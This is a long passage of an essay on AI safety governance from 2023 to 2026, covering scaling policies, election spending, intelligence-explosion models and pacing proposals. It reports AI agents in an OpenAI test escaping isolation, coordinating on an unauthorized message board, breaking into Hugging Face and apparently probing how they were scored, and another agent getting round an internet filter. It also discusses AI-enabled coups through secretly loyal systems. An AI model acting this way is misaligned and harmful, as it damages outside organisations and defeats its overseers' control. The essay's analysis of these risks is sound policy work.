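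METR's 2023 proposal supports both accounts, because METR expected halts but also suggested an exception for a company whose rivals kept going. Readers could easily miss the exception, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. People who joined or praised Anthropic because of that impression have a fair complaint, even if the new policy is better.

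Most replies to the essay were about claims other than the one about company promises, which drew less resistance. Several readers disputed the essay's remark that the AI safety community no longer had an independent existence outside Anthropic. One thought this plausible for technical work, which often needs access to the largest models, but false for governance and public opinion. Another warned that insulting the administration would make national coordination harder. The essay's third part still answers no to the question in its title.

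### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Between 11 and 13 July some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

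METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", according to The Indian Express.

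Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. At both companies, the tests caused the damage before any decision about release.

### Why OpenAI stopped

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters.

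On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It named Astra its first critical model on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026) and AFP reported. The public version refused advanced hacking requests.

The framework probably contributed to the August halts. OpenAI cited the possible critical rating as a reason for tighter controls, and its 2025 rules required safeguards for critical models during development as well as at release. But the announcement came 18 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and the company had made no comparable pause after rating an earlier model high in cybersecurity in February. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules because of the incident, so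 the attack affected both the policy and the training schedule.

In the next halt, OpenAI was reacting to something its agents had already done, and a capability threshold played little part. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

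OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but a test seems to have stopped it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Those tests examined how the model behaved, so they were closer to the alignment evaluations that Shevlane and colleagues had recommended in 2023 than to the capability tests at the center of the first scaling policies. No company appears to have halted training between 2023 and September 2026 only because a model reached a capability threshold.

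### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. He later chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

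Four of the six companies had signed the voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. The promise of an auditor goes further than that text and matches a 2020 request by Miles Brundage and his co-authors. But the 2023 commitments came before anyone knew how well such promises would hold up. By September 2026, OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company, and on 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules because voluntary commitments were not enough. On 29 September it signed another voluntary commitment because the president opposed binding ones, so its signing is little evidence that anyone thought voluntary commitments worked.

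### What critics foresaw and what only events could show

Critics predicted in 2023 that companies would be free to rewrite their promises, and OpenAI rewrote its own in a year and a half. The record is mixed on their other fear, that voluntary policies would replace regulation. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with frameworks like Anthropic's, and legislators in California, New York and the EU drew on these frameworks when writing their rules. Those laws mostly require companies to publish plans and manage risks, and none of the American ones requires a halt at a fixed capability threshold.

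Siméon Campos wanted companies to state the highest probability of disaster they would accept. This would have made a broken promise easier to define, but Anthropic would still have had to estimate the actual probability from a laboratory trial with ambiguous results. Supporters of scaling policies were too optimistic in expecting a crossed threshold to produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. The first threshold brought precautions but little public alarm.

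In 2023, nobody could know whether a company would stop while its rivals continued. OpenAI has since done so, at least for a few weeks, and Meta delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without asking competitors to do the same. These cases disproved the most cynical prediction, that no company would ever hold back unless its rivals did too. Karnofsky's narrower prediction, that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a scaling policy, has held so far. The longest halts followed accidents, and waiting for accidents works only if the first one is small enough to learn from.

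Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi). California can now fine a company that breaks its published safety plan, but Anthropic complies with that law through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its scaling policy. Anthropic can therefore apparently loosen the scaling policy again without changing the plan that the state can enforce.

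## Elections and public campaigning, 2025–2026

Companies can loosen their own safety policies, so people who want lasting rules have to persuade legislators. Until 2025 the safety community mostly relied on experts to do this. Early that year, in the essay that warned the movement against state bills, Leicht argued that expert advice had stopped working and that the movement had nothing to replace it. By the midterm elections of November 2026, groups that wanted stricter AI rules had spent roughly $70 million on candidates.

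### Why officials stopped listening to experts

Leicht's main example of the old method was Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit and founded the country's AI safety institute after repeated meetings with safety advocates. In 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI, and few people could explain it to them. Those who could were free to add their own warnings and proposals.

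By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI and were less interested in neutral briefings. After the fight over SB 1047, the experts no longer looked neutral, and many Republicans saw AI safety as a holdover from Biden-era regulation. One commenter compared this with the American debate over banning nuclear tests in the 1950s. Scientists used their expertise to argue for a ban, equally qualified scientists publicly disagreed, and both the proposal and the scientists' reputation for objectivity suffered.

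Without that special standing, safety advocates needed the kinds of influence other lobbies have, and Leicht thought they had none. People told pollsters they supported safety rules but did not mention AI when asked what mattered most to them. Neither party had adopted the cause. Republicans associated it with Democrats closely enough to punish it, but Democrats did not care about it enough to enact it the next time they won. Congress does pass some bills quietly because neither party gains by fighting over them, but those bills have to require few sacrifices. Slowing AI development could reduce economic growth and might help China, and it contradicted the new administration's promise to deregulate.

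Leicht did not think advocates should count on an accident to change this. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned politicians against nuclear power without killing anyone, but AI might go well until it went catastrophically wrong, and then there might be no second chance.

Leicht warned advocates against renaming their cause without changing its demands. Officials would notice, he argued, if the former head of AI safety came back to Congress as the head of AI security and still wanted limits on open models. He asked which of their 2023 recommendations advocates would actually give up. He also warned against winning in ways that would damage their credibility later, whether through state bills or through alliances with environmentalists against data centers and with industries that feared for their workers' jobs.

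### A new name or a mass movement

The British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes within months of each other. Another reader of Leicht's essay agreed that a new name was not enough, but thought the argument itself could change. In this reader's view, safety concerns the harm a country might do to others, security concerns the harm it might suffer, and governments now cooperate only on security.

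Anthropic's experience supports Leicht. The company had long argued for keeping advanced chips from China, a security policy with bipartisan support. Pigman (2026) reports in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, still accused it in early 2026 of hiring staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda".

Other groups appealed directly to the public. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, began organizing protests in 2023. In early 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and communication over technical research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time. In September 2025 its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that called for an international ban on building superintelligence.

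Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the dispute between these campaigners and people who preferred to work inside governments and companies. The insiders could point to Biden's executive order, the British institute and parts of the EU's AI Act as successes, but Trump had revoked the order and the EU was preparing to delay its law. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US had worked in environmental policy for years and drew a lesson from how oil companies had misled the public about fossil fuels. He thought the safety community was wrong to treat some AI companies as the good ones.

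Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thought AI campaigners could learn from the variety of the climate movement, in which some people protest and others buy shares in oil companies to influence them. She said this works because they all want less warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbors of a planned data center and researchers worried about extinction share no such goal. Leicht objected in September 2025 that crude slogans would take over a broad movement and make careful organizations look like cranks. His fear had some basis, as OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that November after a threat allegedly made by a member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

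De Simone's own worry was that AI would become a partisan issue, as climate change had in the United States.

### Money for candidates

Carrick Flynn, who in 2017 had advised newcomers to hold off on most policy work, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022. A super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to support him, but he lost the Democratic primary. Hashim writes in *The AI midterms have already begun* that the campaign taught effective altruists that money isn't everything.

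AI safety advocates returned to elections partly because their opponents had begun funding campaigns. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. They wanted a single, light set of federal rules in place of state laws, and copied the method of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose 2024 ads attacked or praised candidates on whatever voters cared about and rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, though its main committee reported receiving only $50.3 million directly, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

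Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response. It supports stricter oversight and has separate committees for each party's candidates. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, and it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Axios' source said Anthropic had given nothing more by then, but Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of the $80 million to the company. Many of the other donors are anonymous.

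The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him, nearly a quarter of its total for the election. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who told both companies he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so neither network could claim the result showed what voters thought of the law.

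Supporters called the defeat useful. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attack ads made him famous (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). That is plausible, but the $15 million spent in his favor must have helped too. OpenAI employees were so angry about the campaign that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

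### The November results

| Group | Aim | Reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light federal standard | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races undecided |
| Public First | Stricter oversight, with candidates from both parties | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 won |
| Tomorrow Together | Limits on AI and data centers, through Democrats | $6.5 million | Won all six of its races |
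| Guardrails Alliance | Opposing candidates backed by the AI industry | More than $1 million | Both candidates it campaigned against lost |

These records are weak evidence of which side voters preferred. Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats, and both large networks spent mostly in primaries. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis of campaign filings by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS. Many of the ads never mentioned AI. One praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

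Tomorrow Together's perfect record also looks less impressive because the group supported Democrats in the party's best year in decades. If each of its six candidates had an 85 percent chance of winning without its help, all six would have won 38 percent of the time.

The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 seats in the House, by Wiblin's count. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, and she lost. Carson concluded that support for data centers can't help a candidate. But her opponent had campaigned largely on children's online safety and phone-free schools, and Republicans also lost seats across the country that they had long considered safe.

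### How much AI had to do with it

Americans had become hostile to AI by election day. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. In a Gallup poll quoted by The Up and Up, four in five respondents wanted the government to keep safety rules even if they slowed development. Wiblin adds that nearly the same share of Republicans agreed. Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 races.

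It is less clear that AI changed many votes. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. More said the same of other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers when a New York Times/Siena poll asked voters to name their most important issue in their own words.

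The two results are compatible, because someone can call ten issues major but name only one as the most important. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans. His estimate deserves some weight because he wants strong AI laws and so would have reason to rank AI higher.

The local votes on data centers show more clearly what people wanted, since they did not involve parties or candidates. Hiscott and Hendrycks count 44 wins for restrictions out of 45 measures. But the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Some towns voted because a developer had already proposed a site there, so the measures are not a fair sample of the country.

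### Whether fewer data centers would make AI safer

Most opponents of data centers worry about electricity bills, water and land. Hiscott and Hendrycks doubt that limits on building data centers would do much about catastrophic risk, and a rough calculation supports them. The day after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reported a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US capacity. If none of that 45 percent were built and the largest training runs shrank to 55 percent of their planned size, they would reach the planned size about five months late, assuming they kept growing about fourfold a year.

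A five-month delay could matter if safety researchers used it well, but a moratorium does not require anyone to do so. Developers would probably also shorten the delay by giving their largest models priority on the remaining chips. Some construction would move abroad. Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, where US officials already struggled to find out who was using American chips. A town council can refuse a building permit, but it does not control how a company tests models in existing data centers.

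The argument for joining the opposition to data centers is that they are the part of the AI industry voters can see, and anger about them may produce a Congress willing to regulate models as well. The risk is that legislators will offer cheaper electricity and leave models unregulated.

### Leicht's advice in late 2026

Leicht saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028, but he was at least half wrong about 2026. Jon Ossoff, the Georgia senator, mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech, and Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, wanted laws to protect jobs and lives from "AI billionaires". But the party's campaign was mainly about data centers and rich technology executives. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) found little agreement among the winners on what to do about AI.

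With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to get past a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 40 in the House. Hashim still expects a strong law in early 2027, because Trump may decide to sign one. Wiblin thinks a veto is likely unless something shocking happens first. He sees better chances for modest measures such as protecting models from theft, enforcing chip controls and helping whistleblowers.

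The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a warning shot small enough to survive. Wiblin credits it and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon over the danger of AI with doing more than anything else to build support in Congress. Leicht had considered such an incident possible but advised against counting on one.

The advice to avoid state bills looks mistaken so far. California and New York passed laws that OpenAI and Anthropic later used as a starting point for federal proposals. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led the drafting of state AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state regulation of AI. The attack on Bores was the kind of retaliation Leicht had predicted, but it did not turn voters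 against the law. Wiener had also narrowed SB 53 before it passed, which gave opponents fewer unpopular clauses to blame on the movement, so Leicht's warning about sprawling bills remains largely untested.

He may still be right about data centers. The drawbacks of that alliance would appear only if a ban raised prices or eliminated jobs, and most of the moratoria are only weeks old.

### Defeat, opponents and popularity

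MIRI and PauseAI turned to the public well before AI was an election issue, and MIRI said it did so because it had lost hope in technical research. This is the best evidence that the community was learning from experience. Leicht's diagnosis of the community's defeat also came before the popular backlash, but he drew the opposite conclusion about mass campaigning.

Public First's donors were responding to an opponent. The group started three months after Leading the Future, and Anthropic justified its gift by citing the "vast resources" flowing to groups that opposed AI safeguards. Tomorrow Together came out of Democratic campaign work, and its founders saw AI as an issue their party could win on. Rob Flaherty, one of the founders, described it as a "jump ball" at the start of the election cycle, when voters did not know which party to trust, according to the Associated Press' *Democratic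 political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). After the victory, Tomorrow Together put $1.1 million into research on how to talk to voters about AI before the 2028 election.

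## Preparing for AI that speeds up AI research, 2025–2026

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before the US presidential election that November. Some researchers expect such a system to speed up AI development so much that one or two companies would make the most important decisions over a few months, about models that nobody outside those companies had seen.

Most of the safety community's proposals apply when a company releases a model. Companies promised at the White House in 2023 to test models before release, and the framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would let the government block a release. These measures would not apply to a company that uses its strongest model only to build a stronger one, because it releases nothing. If the gains come from better software, the company may not need more chips either, so limits on compute would do little to slow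 it.

### An old worry

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth to argue that such an explosion might last anywhere from seconds to years. In 2014, Nick Bostrom thought AI might go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. The Asilomar principles covered self-improving systems. In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser told people to prepare for a "crunch time".

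By 2025, researchers had a decade of data on how much effort it takes to improve AI software. There was no AI that did AI research for them to study, so they used this data to estimate whether software improvement would accelerate.

### How AI research could feed on itself

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) considered a company whose AI does all its research on a fixed supply of chips. Let S be the level of the company's software, meaning how much it can get out of a given amount of compute, and R all the research done so far. In a simple version of the model, S grows as R^r, so software doubles r times when total research doubles. Each day's research is proportional to S, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones.

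Good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI doing the research is twice as productive after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, and progress slows. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about 6 months in the first case and about 25 in the second.

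In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) added two quantities to this model. One is how fast software improves on the day the company automates its research, which they guessed would be 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. The other is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, which they put at 6 to 16 further tenfold gains. For r they used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

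They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 percent of runs, AI made more progress in less than one year than it would in three years at recent rates. In about 20 percent, it made more than ten years' worth. They think progress thirty times as fast as today's would require a radically new approach to AI.

Their formula also multiplies the exponent by a number p, which represents the diminishing returns from adding researchers, who duplicate one another's work and share the same chips. If p is 0.3, for example, ten doublings that start at one a month take about 9 months when r is 1.2 and about 13 when r is 0.8. The gap between acceleration and slowdown is then much smaller, and the company's speed at the start matters more. So progress could still be dramatic even if r does not exceed 1.

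### What could stop it

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden assume that more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments, though with diminishing returns. If it can't, thousands of extra AI researchers would spend their time waiting for results. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this assumption in 2025 with data from four AI companies. They found that thinking could replace compute under one set of assumptions but not under another.

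Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, also in 2025, doubted that an explosion driven by software alone would improve algorithms more than tenfold. That is about one year of progress at recent rates. It would still be a shock if it came in a month or two, but institutions could probably catch up.

The shakiest part of the model is its estimate of how much AI can improve before reaching a limit. Davidson and Houlden reasoned that AI training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the way people learn, and then added gains from better data and methods. They admit that this took a lot of guesswork. They also assume that nobody stops to check whether the new systems are safe. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. It is useful mainly for showing which assumptions a confident forecast in either direction depends on.

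### Two pictures of a compressed decade

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might speed up AI research inside one company. The fictional company uses each model to build the next and keeps the best ones to itself. Chinese spies steal one of them. The public learns how dangerous a later model is only through a leak, and a small committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down. AI kills everyone in the ending where the committee votes to continue, while a vote to slow down leaves a handful of people in control of superintelligent AI.

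The forecast behind the scenario is faster than most. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, it fits six years of AI progress into eight months, and their own model gives about a 20 percent chance of faster progress. The AI Futures Project has since changed its date for superintelligence to 2030, the year its 2026 plan assumes superintelligence would arrive without the proposed delay until 2040.

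In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) considered the effects outside AI companies. They calculated that the world can run about 25 times as many AI systems of a given ability each year, because running costs fall about tenfold and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. Once AI systems contribute as much research as people do, total effort would rise enormously, and they expected a century of technological progress in less than a decade. According to their online summary, this holds even if AI never improves its own software.

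"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a scenario in which the past century's developments are compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum during the Cuban missile crisis. Technology advances faster, but people still need time to think, negotiate and hold elections.

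The objection to the software model also applies to this calculation, since 25 times as many researchers do not produce 25 times as many discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that work needing slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics. A tenfold acceleration would still be possible if returns to research effort were much weaker than their more extreme cases require.

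### Why not leave it to the AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of these problems can be left to superintelligent AI, which would solve them better than anyone can now, if people can control it. Nanotechnology is one example, since it would probably come late. They think other problems can't wait. A leader could use moderately advanced AI to seize power before anything smarter existed to advise the rest of society. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the people in office when the intelligence explosion starts will mostly be those elected or appointed beforehand.

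Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future wealth and power to a one-in-five chance of all of it, but a country that has already won has no reason to share. This is a good argument for early agreements, though it depends on each side doubting that it will win, and politicians in a race seldom admit such doubts.

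The proposals for slowing an intelligence explosion vary in quality. Mandatory testing would slow everyone a little, and a country with a big lead could take its time. Another proposal is to speed up algorithmic progress now, so that less remains to discover when AI takes over the research. This is the "overhang" argument again, and it works only if the earlier progress softens the explosion at least as much as it brings forward its start, which nobody knows how to check.

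### Who commands the AI workforce

In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025, Davidson and two colleagues noted that rulers depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI systems that do these jobs might not refuse. The report identifies three ways this could help a small group take power: AI workers could be loyal only to the head of an institution, someone could train AI systems to have a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or a few people could have sole access to the strongest systems. The report considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies the most likely to attempt a coup.

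This changes the purpose of governance. Scaling policies mostly protect society from the model itself or from outsiders who misuse it, but here the danger is the company or government that owns the model, which also writes the rules.

In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Davidson discussed remedies including guardrails, monitoring and AI tools that support checks and balances. One of the harder questions is what an AI system should do when its instructions conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a system told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, who then gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Someone has to decide beforehand how sure the system must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution under which its Claude models should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.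 This is a start, but an insider who wanted a loyal AI would train it differently and keep the instructions secret.

### Rules for models that stay inside

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) on companies' internal use of their own models. It proposed that companies test a model before their staff used it, decide which staff could use it and for which tasks, monitor what it did, and inform a small group of outsiders. It also called for governments and companies to plan together for emergencies. Few of these ideas were new, but applying them before a model reached any customer was.

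| Measure | Purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of internal use | Officials learn of dangerous models before release | California's SB 53 makes large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| Security of model weights | A thief who takes the model also takes the AI workforce | Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened protection; Anthropic only recommends to the industry the level needed to stop governments |
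| Rules on who directs AI workers | No executive or official can turn them to private ends | Company documents only |
| An agreed trigger point | Officials recognize the explosion when it starts | None agreed |

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that the trigger for action should be AI automating half of machine-learning researchers' work. They feared that if progress came in modest steps, no single step would seem like the right moment to act. They also wanted officials to be able to use the best AI models, since civil servants working on sensitive subjects often can't use tools that the public can. Another proposal, from the 2026 debate on pacing, would legally require a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor.

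Two of the goals conflict. Keeping a powerful model under tight security and giving it to few people makes theft and misuse less likely, but it also creates the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his colleagues. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to have access to frontier AI and data centers to be spread across democratic countries. OpenAI's decision to reserve its Astra model's full hacking abilities for selected customers was a sensible precaution against criminals, but it also let a company choose who gets a strategic advantage. Giving auditors, courts and legislators access would help with both problems, though each new user adds a risk of leaks.

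The attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face during a test was a stronger argument for internal rules than any of these papers.

### How much research AI already does

In January 2026 METR found that AI models' time horizon, the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes humans, had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. From about 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon would reach 160 hours, a working month, in about 11 months at the faster rate or two years at the slower one. The tasks are self-contained and mostly easy to score, whereas much of a researcher's job is deciding what is worth doing.

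In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work they had done. The same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

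According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI also says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the agents would quadruple OpenAI's research labor. But if labor and compute contribute equally to research, that would only double research output, and duplicated work would reduce the gain further.

There have been few outside checks of how well AI can do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that the agents' research judgment lags behind their coding.

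Measures of overall progress don't yet show a self-sustaining loop. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. If software accounts for half of AI progress, doubling the pace of software progress would raise that rate to about 21. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the index rose at about 16 points a year. This is a crude test, because benchmark points may not track research progress evenly and companies also paused some training in 2026. But progress still seems to depend on more chips and staff every year. Dario Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen across the industry", and he could be right about automation even if the process isn't feeding itself.

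Partial automation already makes a company fall further behind if it pauses alone. 80,000 Hours points out that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's software improved eight times as fast, Davidson and Houlden's median, while its compute grew as usual, the rival would make as much progress during that month as it makes in about four and a half months today.

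### AI as a normal technology

Some computer scientists reject this view entirely and see AI as a normal technology like electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. After a method is invented, companies still have to build useful products, and people and organizations have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

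AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital system for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which comes too late for an early warning. On this view, such failures and the regulations they lead to limit how fast AI is adopted, and people will keep control of AI by making its oversight a large part of their jobs.

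This account is persuasive for hospitals and most offices, but it applies less well to AI companies, which can use a new model the day they finish it without a regulator's approval. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its merged code in May 2026. If the feedback model is wrong, compute limits and the difficulty of choosing good research questions are more likely reasons than slow adoption. Slow adoption would still delay the wider century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

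The two sides also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Those who see AI as a normal technology want policymakers to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient, and they think drastic controls aimed at superintelligence would do harm if it never comes. Having companies report their internal use of AI should suit them, because it reduces uncertainty and restricts little, but rules that limit AI to a few trusted organizations would not.

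### Why 2025

Concern about AI that speeds up AI research predates 2025. Davidson modeled the automation of AI research in 2023, while he was at Open Philanthropy, and Google DeepMind made machine-learning research one of the risk areas in its 2024 safety framework. In 2025 the subject grew from one item in a list of dangers into a field with its own institute, Forethought. Forethought published the papers by MacAskill, Davidson and their co-authors, and describes itself in *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* as a nonprofit researching how to prepare now.

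New measurements contributed to this shift but came too late to be its main cause. METR published its first time-horizon study on 19 March 2025, eight days after "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" appeared, though the *AI 2027* forecast did use METR's trend. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, came early enough to influence both works and made it easier to believe that AI would soon do research.

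The US government's turn against AI safety rules in January 2025 probably made AI that speeds up AI research a more attractive subject for the AI safety community, since companies can adopt internal rules without Congress. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also wanted treaties, mandatory testing and better-prepared officials, which suggests they had not given up on governments.

Fashion is harder to rule out as an explanation. Much of the influential work came from one small institute within about six months, and its authors borrowed from people they knew. For instance, Davidson and Houlden's comparison with *AI 2027* relies on conversions by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety group. There are therefore fewer independent opinions than papers. The papers do state their assumptions, though, and AI companies could now estimate Eth and Davidson's r from their own records.

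## Proposals to pace AI development, 2026

Pacing means slowing AI development without stopping it. In 2023, the people who asked for a slowdown mostly worked outside the leading AI companies. By the end of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was asking Congress to limit the speed of AI development.

The change began on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company.

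According to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), the signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the statement easy for employers to accept. OpenAI endorsed it and said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a message reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman was a little more direct on a podcast, where he said that pacing might be necessary to give society time to "harden around" new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

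### Amodei's September essay

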